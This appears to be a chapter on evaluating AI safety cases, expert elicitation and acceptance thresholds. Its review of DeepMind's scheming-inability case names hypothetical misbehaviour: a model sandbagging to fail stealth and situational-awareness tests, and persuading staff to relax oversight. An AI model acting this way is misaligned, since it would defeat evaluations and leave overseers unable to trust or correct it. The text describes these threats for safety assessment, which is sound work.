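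But two arguments often share a premise. If both assume that testers brought out the model's full capabilities, and a reviewer is 90% confident of that, adding more arguments that rely on the same premise cannot raise her confidence in the case above 90%. The supplier would do better to find a different kind of evidence, such as an examination of the model's internal workings.

Barrett and colleagues recognise that these calculations depend on probabilities that are hard to obtain, and they experimented with estimates from simulated experts. Many safety engineers doubt that such numbers mean much. Of 19 practitioners interviewed in one study, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves attach little significance to the absolute value of the final figure, and recommend using it to compare versions of an argument or to find the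 parts most worth improving. Even rough estimates can be used this way. If one component is at 90% and the other six are at 99%, further work on the six can't raise the total above 90%.

### An outside review of DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what its developers intend. The argument has two steps:

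1. A misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, judging by its results on 5 tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined this argument with Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months. Each first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. The team then checked the scope and logic, weighed the evidence, searched for counter-examples, and built three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the evidence doesn't justify the conclusion.

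The reviewers found the scope of DeepMind's safety case unclear. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. The top-level claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but most of the argument concerns harm through scheming. DeepMind described the setting as "internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind itself or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. It also didn't specify whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with its tools, memory and monitoring.

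DeepMind never defined "severe harm" in the case. In another paper it described severe harm as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and argued that society should decide where the threshold lies. The reviewers replied that a developer still has to say what its own claim covers. They adopted a threshold of $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind's view of who should set the limit for society is reasonable, but a reader can't check a claim whose central term is undefined, and two readers could accept all the evidence and still disagree about whether the claim is true.

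The reviewers also found too little support for DeepMind's assumption that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind inferred from this assumption that an AI model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. It said the assumption was supported by "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI models with employees. As counter-examples, they cited the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in July 2024, and the software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012.

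These examples are weaker than they look. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were accidental, so they refute the premise as DeepMind worded it but don't show that a saboteur could easily have escaped notice. The reviewers also mention Société Générale, where a trader hid huge unauthorised positions from the bank. That case is closer to scheming and probably deserved more attention.

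The premise that a model needs at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm had a similar problem. DeepMind cited two works as evidence for it, but according to the reviewers, neither establishes that threshold, and one also describes alignment failures that require no situational awareness.

The argument's second step assumes that showing a model lacks either situational awareness or stealth is enough. The reviewers disagree, because a model without situational awareness could find the information it needs in its prompt, and a model without stealth could persuade employees to relax their oversight. They recommend showing that both abilities are absent. If DeepMind were 80% confident that each ability is absent, and its doubts were independent, it could be 96% confident that at least one is absent but only 64% confident that both are. The doubts aren't independent, though, since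 a model that deliberately underperforms could fail both sets of tests.

The evidence was also weaker than the number of tests suggested. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness depended on whether the model realised it had to change a configuration file. The reviewers thought that only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. They concluded that the results moderately confirmed that the model did poorly on these tasks, but only weakly confirmed that it lacked the abilities in real use.

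DeepMind had already raised several of these doubts, including deliberate underperformance and the small size of its human comparison groups. The reviewers objected that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

DeepMind explained what it meant by the top-level claim before the review began, and it had a chance to comment on a draft. As the reviewers understood it, DeepMind deliberately worded the claim broadly because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. That explains the difference in scope, but it makes the conclusion depend even more on the poorly supported premise about oversight.

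The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they weren't sure DeepMind had intended it for one. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the authors' natural bias in favour of their own argument. Their findings are therefore good evidence that the case couldn't justify deployment by itself, but not that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers also praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument.

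### Which techniques helped

The simplest technique, having each of the six people read the case alone and write down their doubts, seems to have worked very well. Those doubts already included many of the faults in the final report, and more experienced members found more of them. The group never fully analyzed a few of the early points, such as the assumption that a model either can or can't scheme, when it might be partly able to. Reading alone also kept the first person to speak from steering the others.

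The counter-examples and counter-cases helped test premises that the argument depended on heavily. Two people checked the logic by each taking one branch of the argument and then criticising each other's work, which produced a list of defeaters attached to specific claims.

Weighing the evidence formally was less productive. The two people who did it valued having to look at each test from several angles, but didn't find the results directly useful. They reported verbal grades such as "weak confirmation" instead of probabilities, because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped. They recommend the exercise only if there is time. The team didn't estimate overall confidence, since Assurance 2.0 reserves that for arguments that have passed the earlier checks.

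All of this is one team's account of its own work, and no comparison group reviewed the same case by other means. Bloomfield, one of the six, also co-authored the method. The team had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before and already knew what to look for, so the success of the first reading doesn't show that experienced people could do without most of the procedure.

The review would probably have been shorter if the team had been in regular contact with DeepMind. The reviewers could then have rejected the case as soon as they noticed that basic definitions were missing, and asked for them before spending months on the rest. There is little point in weighing the evidence for a claim until both sides know what it means, so a hospital can also reject a supplier's safety case early and ask for any missing definitions.

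### Language models as reviewers

Four person-months is a lot of work for one round of review, so developers may want to automate part of it. Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could apply the four GSN criteria to assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases and similar arguments about properties such as security. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each reviewed four cases, including one for a pump that delivers painkillers. Each model received three kinds of prompt and repeated every review five times, which produced 960 reviews.

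The models rated the cases from 1 (no errors) to 5 (completely flawed). Their average ratings were all between 2.5 and 3.75, but their agreement was close to chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, and nine of the 12 values were negative. Kappa exaggerates the disagreement because it treats a 3 and a 4 as complete disagreement, but the results still provide no sign that the models applied a common standard. An average rating from such a panel would be a poor basis for accepting a case.

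The written comments were more helpful than the ratings. A researcher graded every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), using guidelines agreed with a colleague. When the prompt explained the task step by step, average grades ranged from 1.1 to 2.05 for informativeness but from 1.55 to 3.95 for usefulness. The reviews were often detailed and clear but not much help in improving the case. DeepSeek-R1 did best overall, followed by GPT-4.1. All four models did worse without step-by-step instructions.

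The pump case includes a claim that the design prevents overinfusion, with no evidence to support it. DeepSeek-R1 noticed this and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. The case uses the same label for a claim about underinfusion, which does have support, and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly reported that neither claim had any. Models also missed some unsupported claims and duplicate labels, and criticised cases for relying on outside documents that the researchers hadn't given the models.

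Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have to refine the reviews. The study had no agreed list of the faults in each case, so it can't show what share of the real faults the models found. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may make fewer of these mistakes.

The models were generally most useful for checking well-formedness, where a person can verify a reported duplicate label or missing piece of evidence in a minute. A proposed defeater takes longer to check, but a false one only wastes the reviewer's time. The greater risk is that reviewers stop looking for problems on their own once a model has given them a list. They could avoid this by writing down their doubts before reading the model's, just as members of the team that reviewed DeepMind's case wrote down theirs before reading one another's.

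## Structured expert judgement and negotiation between stakeholders

The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case expressed its confidence in words because it found probabilities too subjective, but some decisions need numbers. Suppose the model that summarises patient records sometimes leaves out an allergy, and the hospital's board wants to know how many harmful errors to expect in 10,000 summaries. The hospital has too little data to calculate this, so it has to ask experts. The board must also decide how heavily to weigh harmful errors against the staff time the model saves.

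A question such as "How serious is this risk?" mixes a factual matter, the error rate, with a preference about how much each error should count. A doctor might answer "moderate" because she expects many errors but considers most of them minor, while an auditor might give the same answer because she expects few errors but considers each one serious. The board would wrongly conclude that they agree, so it should ask about the error rate and the preference separately.

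### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method for collecting expert estimates in the 1950s. It works as follows:

1. Every expert reads the same briefing, makes an estimate alone and writes down the reasons.
2. A facilitator circulates a summary of the estimates and reasons without names.
3. The experts revise their estimates. The facilitator repeats the process until the answers settle or the planned rounds run out.

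Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. Suppose five experts estimate 2, 3, 4, 5 and 40 harmful errors per 10,000 summaries. The 40 comes from a nurse whose patients often have translated notes, which the others hadn't considered. After reading her reasons, the others revise their estimates to 4, 5, 5 and 6, and she lowers hers to 20. If the facilitator reports the median, the panel's answer is 5. The nurse had a chance to persuade the others, but the median would still be 5 if her final estimate were 2,000.

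The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi. Experts first study the question and estimate alone, then discuss one another's answers and make a second private estimate. The analyst combines the second estimates mathematically. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking, not to reach consensus. Averaging the same final estimates as before gives 8, so the nurse's dissent affects the result.

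In IDEA, experts also give the lowest and highest plausible values and their confidence that the truth lies between them. Because people choose different levels of confidence, analysts often rescale the ranges to a common level. If an expert's best guess is 10 and she is 60% sure that the truth lies between 6 and 18, her 80% range runs from 10 − 4 × (80/60) ≈ 4.7 to 10 + 8 × (80/60) ≈ 20.7.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who specialises in risk, devised a method that gives more influence to experts who have done well on test questions. The analyst knows the answers to these questions but the experts don't. For each one, an expert gives a value that she thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, a median, and a value with a 95% chance of being too high. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about one answer fall below her lowest value, nine in each of the two middle intervals,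 and one above her highest. Suppose the nurse and a software engineer on the panel do as follows:

| | Below the lowest value | Lowest value to median | Median to highest value | Above the highest value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | |
| Nurse | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Engineer | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.0009 |

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With *N* questions, expected shares *p<sub>i</sub>* and observed shares *s<sub>i</sub>*, the analyst calculates

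2*N* Σ *s<sub>i</sub>* ln(*s<sub>i</sub>*/*p<sub>i</sub>*)

and compares it with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The engineer's ranges were too narrow, since nine of the 20 answers fell outside them. Cooke's method multiplies calibration by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, so an expert can't do well simply by giving enormous ones. It usually ignores anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff.

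If only the nurse and a pharmacist pass, with 0.7 and 0.3 of the influence, Cooke's method combines their probability distributions in those proportions. If their original estimates of 40 and 5 are the means of their distributions, the combined mean is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 5 = 29.5. Delphi with a median gave 5 and IDEA gave 8. Cooke's method doesn't require experts to agree, but it can leave most of them with no influence.

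Cooke's method depends on test questions that resemble the real question. An expert who was well calibrated about older hospital software may not be well calibrated about language models, and there are few questions with known answers about risks that nobody has seen before. That may be why the AI studies below give their experts equal influence.

### Accuracy and standing

Giving people influence according to their past accuracy makes sense for estimating the error rate, but not for deciding how much an error should count, because no test question has a correct answer about that. A patient who is bad at estimating error rates can still say how much she minds a missed allergy. Her claim to influence rests on her standing, which may come from bearing the harm, having legal rights or being accountable for the result. Standing doesn't improve anyone's estimates, and a chief executive with the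 authority to buy the model may have no idea how often it fails.

A pharmacist could contribute as both an expert and a stakeholder. The hospital should weight her estimate of the error rate by her track record, and her view of how bad an error is by her role. If she gives one overall score, the hospital can't weight the two separately.

Stakeholders can also disagree about what should give someone influence over a decision. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable different groups are to AI risks and how responsible each is for addressing them. For nearly all the risks, people affected by AI decisions had a median vulnerability of 4 or 5, but their median responsibility was usually only 2 or 3. Developers of general-purpose models had a median responsibility of 4 or 5. Affected people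 should therefore have the most influence if it depends on vulnerability, but developers and regulators should have the most if it depends on responsibility. Experts can estimate how vulnerable each group is, but they have no special authority to choose between these principles.

### From a security puzzle to a probability

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues used the IDEA protocol in a pilot study of cyberattacks. Experts estimated the probability that a criminal group already inside a large company's systems would succeed in creating and deploying malware. Forecasters in another study had put this at 25% if the group had no help from a language model. The aim was to find out how much the figure would rise if the group had a model that could solve particular tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles.

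The researchers chose five tasks that took the fastest human teams between 7 and 330 minutes. For each task, experts assumed it was the hardest one the model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read about the task and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half minutes to revise. Of 20 people invited, seven finished every task, and the researchers removed the data of two who misread the question.

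The experts thought that the models available in early 2025 would raise the probability from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that could solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the tasks came in order of increasing difficulty. Showing the tasks in random order would have been a useful check.

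The discussion did clear up some confusion. On the easiest task, one expert initially estimated 75%, while the other six gave estimates between 25% and 35%. After the discussion, that expert lowered the estimate to 30%.

Its effect on a harder task is more worrying. The experts worked in two separate groups, A and B, and the published estimates for a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team 244 minutes include these:

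| Group | First estimates | Average | Final estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 51.7% | 55%, 60%, 60% | 58.3% |
| B | 32%, 35% | 33.5% | 33%, 33% | 33% |

Discussion brought people closer together within each group, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. If the researchers had convened only one group, they would have seen near agreement and had no reason to suspect that another group would agree on a different answer. This evidence comes from only five people and one task, but Murray and colleagues found the same split more broadly.

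They traced the disagreement to two lines of reasoning. People in Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. People in Group B thought that real malware involves many messy, connected problems, so solving isolated puzzles says little about a model's ability to help with it. Another round of discussion might have changed the numbers without settling who was right. Murray and colleagues recommend an experiment that measures how much a model helps people with realistic tasks, which would bear directly on the question.

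### Nine experts and a ransomware attack

A larger study, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covered whole attacks instead of one step. It estimated yearly damage as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The researchers built nine models of this kind for different attacks and asked human experts to make estimates for one of them, which covered ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. They approached 43 people, and nine agreed to take part. The ransomware model had ten factors, most of which needed a separate estimate for each of five levels of AI capability. To save work, the researchers didn't ask about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success. The experts first made their estimates alone, then met online with facilitators who had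 strong forecasting records, and then estimated again.

The researchers ran a simulation that repeatedly picked one expert at random and took every factor from that person's answers, rather than averaging the experts' answers for each factor. For example, suppose one expert expects 10 attacks a year with a 10% chance of success, and another expects 100 attacks with a 50% chance. They predict 1 and 50 successful attacks, which average 25.5. Averaging each factor first would give 55 attacks with a 30% chance of success, or 16.5 successful attacks, based on a combination that neither expert believes. Keeping each expert's answers together also preserves the range from 1 to 50, so a reader can see how much the experts disagree.

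Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as people might if they took their colleagues' disagreement as a reason for doubt. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. This correlation doesn't measure accuracy, because an outlier could be right and the rest of the group wrong. To find out who deserved more influence, the researchers would have needed test questions like Cooke's.

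Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because only probabilities are capped at 100%. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attacks was a third of the starting value for attacks without AI, apparently because the expert ignored that value. For one factor, another expert gave the same answer at every level of AI capability. A facilitator should ask about answers like these before treating them as disagreement. The nine experts were also a convenience sample, and the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

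### What 272 experts agreed on

Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study of 24 kinds of AI risk between September and November 2025, with 272 experts, 214 of whom completed every round. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. In the later rounds, they saw the distribution of earlier answers and one another's anonymous comments.

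For vulnerability and responsibility, the researchers defined consensus as at least 90% of ratings falling within one point of the median and more than 60% falling exactly on it. A supplement to the paper gives the second threshold as 50% instead of 60%, which can change the result. For example, if 55% of experts answer 5, 37% answer 4 and 8% answer 3, the panel reaches consensus under the 50% threshold but not under the 60% threshold.

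The experts reached consensus in 81% of the cases where the median rating of a group's vulnerability was 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), but in only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues take this to show that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. Some of the difference may come from the definition of consensus. On a scale that stops at 5, a median of 5 means that more than half the ratings are exactly 5, so the second condition is already met if the threshold is 50% and nearly met if it is 60%. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee this. If 30% answer 2, 40% answer 3 and 30% answer 4, everyone is within one point of the median, but the panel still fails the second condition. The first condition is harder to meet at a median of 5, because only two grades lie within a point of 5, while three lie within a point of 3.

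To rate severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. The paper reports the averages, and the researchers didn't apply a consensus test. Assuming organisations and governments continued as they were, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. For dangerous AI capabilities it was 21.5%, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval shows how precisely the study estimated the panel's average, not how closely the experts agreed. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts differed sharply over catastrophic outcomes.

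These averages may also be unreliable as forecasts. The experts specialised in AI risk but had no tested record of forecasting. People who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do.

The severity scale mixes facts with preferences. "Catastrophic" can mean more than 1 million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. If those two thresholds were equally bad, one death would count the same as $100,000, but American government agencies often value preventing a death at more than $10 million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms at each level may not be equivalent. Even so, two experts could give the same percentage while predicting very different outcomes, if one is thinking about money and the other about deaths.

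The study's two other ratings are vulnerability and responsibility. Saeri and colleagues regard disagreement about vulnerability as mostly empirical, since better evidence could show who is exposed to a risk. They regard disagreement about responsibility as mostly normative. For example, two of the experts could accept the same facts about who did what and still disagree about who is responsible. One compared general-purpose AI to a knife and argued that users should bear more of the blame for discrimination than developers. The other wanted to hold cloud providers highly responsible, because many developers rely on the bias checks those providers supply.

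Even the responsibility ratings involve some factual judgement, because the survey defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence. Two experts who agree that a cloud provider could prevent some harm may still disagree about whether it is obliged to. A single rating doesn't show which part they disagree about, so experts should rate each part separately in a future survey.

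### Simulated panels

A three-round Delphi usually takes three or four months, so several researchers have tried replacing the experts with language models. For their ransomware scenario, Murray, Quarks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five expert personas and compared its answers with those of the nine human experts. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and it predicted a much smaller increase in total damage, in some cases less than a tenth of what the humans predicted.

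The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. Five personas of one model share the same training, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. On some factors, they predicted that an AI able to solve a harder task would help less than one able to solve only an easier task, even though the instructions said the more capable AI could do both. The researchers used simulated estimates for all nine attacks but had human estimates to compare them with for only one. One cybersecurity expert checked the simulated values for implausible ones.

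In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated panels more thoroughly. They began with benchmark scores because nobody can check an estimate against the true probability of a future attack. They hid an AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel of five personas to predict it from other agents' scores. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1, the predictions had an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on three benchmarks. Predicting the average of the other scores gave errors of 12.3 to 20 points.

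The predictions depended heavily on knowing which agents were involved. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the predictions' correlation with the true scores fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench, and from 0.92 to −0.40 on another benchmark. They reasonably see this as a sign that the panels use relevant evidence. But knowing that one AI agent is better than another is different from knowing how much damage criminals could do with it. The test also used a single round of estimates, so it doesn't show that the simulated discussion improved the estimates. The panellists' plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases.

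Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human panels, including the malware pilot and a study of how melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities and differed most on distant projections and open-ended counts. In a ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz traced one difference to ambiguous wording, corrected the question and ran it again. Simulated panels make this cheap, which is probably the best argument for them. A hospital could use one to find the flaws in its questions before paying human experts to answer them.

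Simulating stakeholders is harder to justify. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, which has not been peer reviewed, Ross and Ross (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash Preview to plan Germany's energy transition to 2050. A single model played all five experts, who had to argue, note any dissent and then reach a consensus on each item. A simulated stakeholder panel later negotiated trade-offs between criteria such as public acceptance and speed of construction, and chose a pathway.

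Ross and Ross kept transcripts of more than 250,000 words so that people can check every step. Readers can find a bad argument in a transcript, but they can't tell from it whether German consumers or companies would accept the trade-offs made in their name. Researchers could test the model's predictions by comparing the simulated preferences with those of real people, but even a perfect prediction wouldn't give the model the standing to consent for anyone.

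### Negotiating a measure of fairness

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *EARN Fairness*, studied negotiation between real people. EARN stands for explain, ask, review and negotiate. Their 18 participants had no background in AI and took the part of people whose credit a model rates. The process had four steps:

1. Explain: in an individual session, each person explored eight measures of fairness with an interactive tool, which showed how they applied to the model's decisions.
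2. Ask: the person ranked their three favourite measures, set limits on unfairness and gave reasons.
3. Review: a team went through the definitions together, so that its members meant the same thing by each measure.
4. Negotiate: the team chose or created a measure that matched or reconciled everyone's preferences.

The order of steps in EARN has some of the same advantages as IDEA, because people form a view before others can influence them and settle what the terms mean before arguing about the choice. But in the last step, IDEA's analyst combines whatever estimates remain, while an EARN team has to produce an answer that its members can share.

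A team can sometimes satisfy stakeholders who want different measures by combining them. Suppose one person wants applicants with truly good credit to have the same chance of a good rating in both groups (equal opportunity), and another wants the same for applicants with truly bad credit (predictive equality). They can agree on equalised odds, which requires both.

Other preferences conflict mathematically. The outcome test requires that, among applicants rated good, the share who actually have good credit be the same in each group. Suppose 80 of the 100 applicants in one group have good credit, and 50 of the 100 in another. A model that gives good ratings to 90% of the applicants with good credit and 20% of those with bad credit in each group satisfies equalised odds. In the first group, it rates 76 people good, of whom 72 (95%) have good credit. In the second, it rates 55 people good, of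 whom 45 (82%) have good credit, so it fails the outcome test. People who favour different tests would have to compromise, for example by accepting a limited gap on both.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the process helps people express and negotiate their preferences, and suggest that the strategies their teams used could guide larger exercises. Their study of the process is encouraging because they treat people without AI expertise as able to negotiate over formal measures, but it doesn't establish which measure a lender should adopt.

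All the participants were also on the same side of the loan. A lender who loses money on bad loans and an applicant who fears an unfair rejection have more to disagree about, and the lender can usually walk away. Luo and colleagues cite earlier research on lending in which data scientists preferred measures that compare groups, while lending specialists focused on how individuals are treated. A negotiation among these parties would be a harder test. In the later Glasgow and Fujitsu studies, participants often built their own measures, which suggests that a fixed list of eight may also be too short.

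Stakeholders can also reach a joint choice by voting. Luo and colleagues describe WeBuildAI, a project in which people's votes determined how an algorithm distributed donated food. Voting takes less time than negotiation and doesn't require anyone to change their mind, but it can't produce a measure that wasn't on the ballot.

### When to seek consensus

On questions of fact, experts should discuss their estimates but shouldn't have to agree. Discussion exposes misreadings, as it seems to have done for the expert who started at 75%, but pressure to agree afterwards can hide real uncertainty. Suppose the hospital would suspend its model at more than 10 harmful errors per 10,000 summaries. The panel's median estimate is 5, but the nurse who works with translated notes still expects 20. The board would probably act differently if it knew her estimate than if it saw only the median. It could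 test the model on translated notes before deciding, which would be more useful than persuading her to say 10.

A board that receives five separate estimates may pick the one that suits it. The hospital can limit this by deciding in advance how to combine the estimates, and by reporting each estimate and the reasons for it alongside the combined result.

Consensus is more useful when stakeholders must act together. The doctor, the records manager and the auditor can agree on a purchase without agreeing on weights. The auditor might accept Model B if the supplier links every sentence of a summary to the original record, which would meet much of her need to trace errors. Averaging the weights from a swing-weighting exercise could not have produced that arrangement. People who help to shape a decision may also be more willing to carry it out.

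Requiring everyone to agree gives the most power to whoever minds delay least. If an auditor is content to keep using paper records while a doctor is desperate for help, the auditor can hold out for better terms. A deadline, followed by a majority vote if there is still no agreement, would weaken that advantage. Patients who aren't part of the negotiation would still need minimum requirements to protect them.

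Stakeholders can also accept a decision without giving up their objections. The auditor could vote for Model B and still put on record that she thinks it is too hard to inspect. If staff later struggle to trace errors, the hospital can see that she foresaw the problem and read her reasons. Minutes that reported only that everyone agreed would have left this out.

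## How much confidence is enough to accept a safety case

Suppose the hospital's doctor and auditor have both read the supplier's safety case for the model that summarises patient records. They agree about all the evidence, and each is 95% confident in the top-level claim that the model is safe. The doctor votes to start using it and the auditor votes to send the case back. They disagree about the acceptance threshold, here the level of confidence at which a decision-maker treats a system as safe enough. More evidence might bring their votes together, although neither has misread the evidence they have.

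### The break-even point

Let *p* be the confidence that the model is safe, *B* the benefit of using it if it is safe, and *L* the loss from using it if it isn't. Both are measured against not using it, which counts as zero. The expected value of using the model is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is positive when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*)

The doctor thinks an unsafe model would do nine times as much harm as a safe one would do good (*L* = 9*B*), so her threshold is 90%. The auditor thinks the ratio is 99 to 1, so her threshold is 99%. At 95% confidence, the doctor expects a gain of 0.95*B* − 0.05 × 9*B* = 0.5*B* from accepting the safety case, while the auditor expects a loss of 4*B*.

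The confidence needed depends only on the ratio of *L* to *B*. Confidence of 95% is enough if *L* is less than 19 times *B*, because 0.95/0.05 = 19. The doctor and the auditor should therefore discuss whether an unsafe model would do more than 19 times as much harm as a safe one would do good, which is a more useful question than whether the safety case is "convincing".

*B* and *L* are both measured against not using the model, which is easy to forget. Suppose staff make 8 harmful errors per 10,000 summaries written by hand, a safe model would make 2 and an unsafe one 20. Counting only errors, *B* is 6, *L* is 12 and the threshold is 67%. A reviewer who compared the model with a perfect record would count even the safe version as a loss, so no level of confidence would satisfy her.

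The formula also leaves out a third option, waiting and testing. If a two-month trial would show for certain whether the model is safe, the hospital could use the model only if it passed, for an expected gain of 0.95*B* minus the cost of the trial and the delay. Both women should prefer the trial if that cost is less than 0.45*B*, even though they disagree about what to do without one.

High thresholds are hard to reach because small doubts about separate premises add up. With seven independent premises, the auditor's 99% threshold would require about 99.86% confidence in each.

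### Inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid judgements like the doctor's and the auditor's. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a value judgement. In Rudner's example, anyone would demand stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

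Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide how to act, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. People can use the same hypothesis for many purposes with different stakes, so no single threshold would suit them all. At the hospital, the reviewers would report 95% and the board would apply its own *L* and *B*. This is attractive because it separates factual estimates from preferences, and the board has a better claim than the reviewers to decide what the hospital should risk.

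Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, and so still faces the same problem. His argument isn't fully persuasive, because people can hold a degree of belief without first accepting a claim about it.

Heather Douglas made a stronger objection in 2000. Scientists make many choices before they reach a probability, and each can lead to error in either direction. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. How they classify a doubtful slide can lead a study to overstate or understate the danger.

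The hospital's reviewers face the same choice when a summary leaves out a mild reaction to penicillin. If 1,000 summaries contain 2 clear harmful errors and 6 doubtful ones, the error rate is 0.2% or 0.8%, depending on whether they count the doubtful ones. The 95% they report to the board reflects that choice.

Reviewers can report both error rates and the confidence that follows from each. This works for two or three important choices, but a long evaluation involves hundreds, and no board could consider every combination. The board can instead tell reviewers in advance which kind of mistake would be worse. Douglas also holds that values can affect how much evidence a reviewer demands but can't replace evidence, so a supplier's need for the contract is no reason to believe that its model is safe.

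### Catastrophic and uneven harm

The formula becomes much less useful when *L* is enormous. If *L* is a million times *B*, the threshold is about 99.9999%, and nobody can tell whether an argument deserves 99.99% confidence or 99.9999%. The chance that the reviewers overlooked a flaw in the argument is probably much greater than the difference between those two levels. Treating the loss as infinite doesn't help, because no confidence short of certainty would then justify deployment. If refusing to deploy also carried some small chance of catastrophe, the formula would yield no threshold.

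Expected value also works best for repeatable decisions. If a regulator approves 20 models at 95% confidence each, it should expect one to be unsafe. With *L* = 9*B*, the 19 safe models bring a total benefit of 19*B*, which more than covers the loss of 9*B*. But an unrecoverable loss ends the series, so later gains can't make up for it.

Even a moderate loss is a problem if it falls on different people from those who benefit. Suppose a safe model is worth 100 points to staff, who save time, and 10 to patients, while an unsafe one harms patients by 900 points and doesn't affect staff. The confidence threshold is 900/1,010, or 89%, for everyone together and 900/910, or 99%, for patients alone. At 95% confidence, using the model has an expected gain overall but an expected loss for patients. The hospital could use part of the staff's gain to pay a pharmacist to check the riskiest summaries,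 or set a minimum requirement that protects patients directly.

The supplier's own threshold may be lower still. If the supplier earns £100,000 from a safe model and its contract limits its loss from an unsafe one to £100,000, it breaks even at 50% confidence. This is a good reason for someone other than the supplier to set the threshold.

### How organisations write thresholds

Few organisations write down *p*, *L* and *B*. Stelling and colleagues found that AI companies' safety policies generally lacked a quantitative risk tolerance. Organisations write thresholds in several other ways:

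| Type | Form | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Probability times harm must stay below a limit | Someone has to estimate both |
| Capability level | Safeguards apply once a system can do a specified thing | Capability alone doesn't determine how much harm follows |
| Comparison with a baseline | The system must not add too much to the risk that exists without it | The answer depends on the baseline |
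| As low as reasonably practicable | Reduce the risk until further reductions cost far too much for what they achieve | Someone has to judge what is "far too much" |

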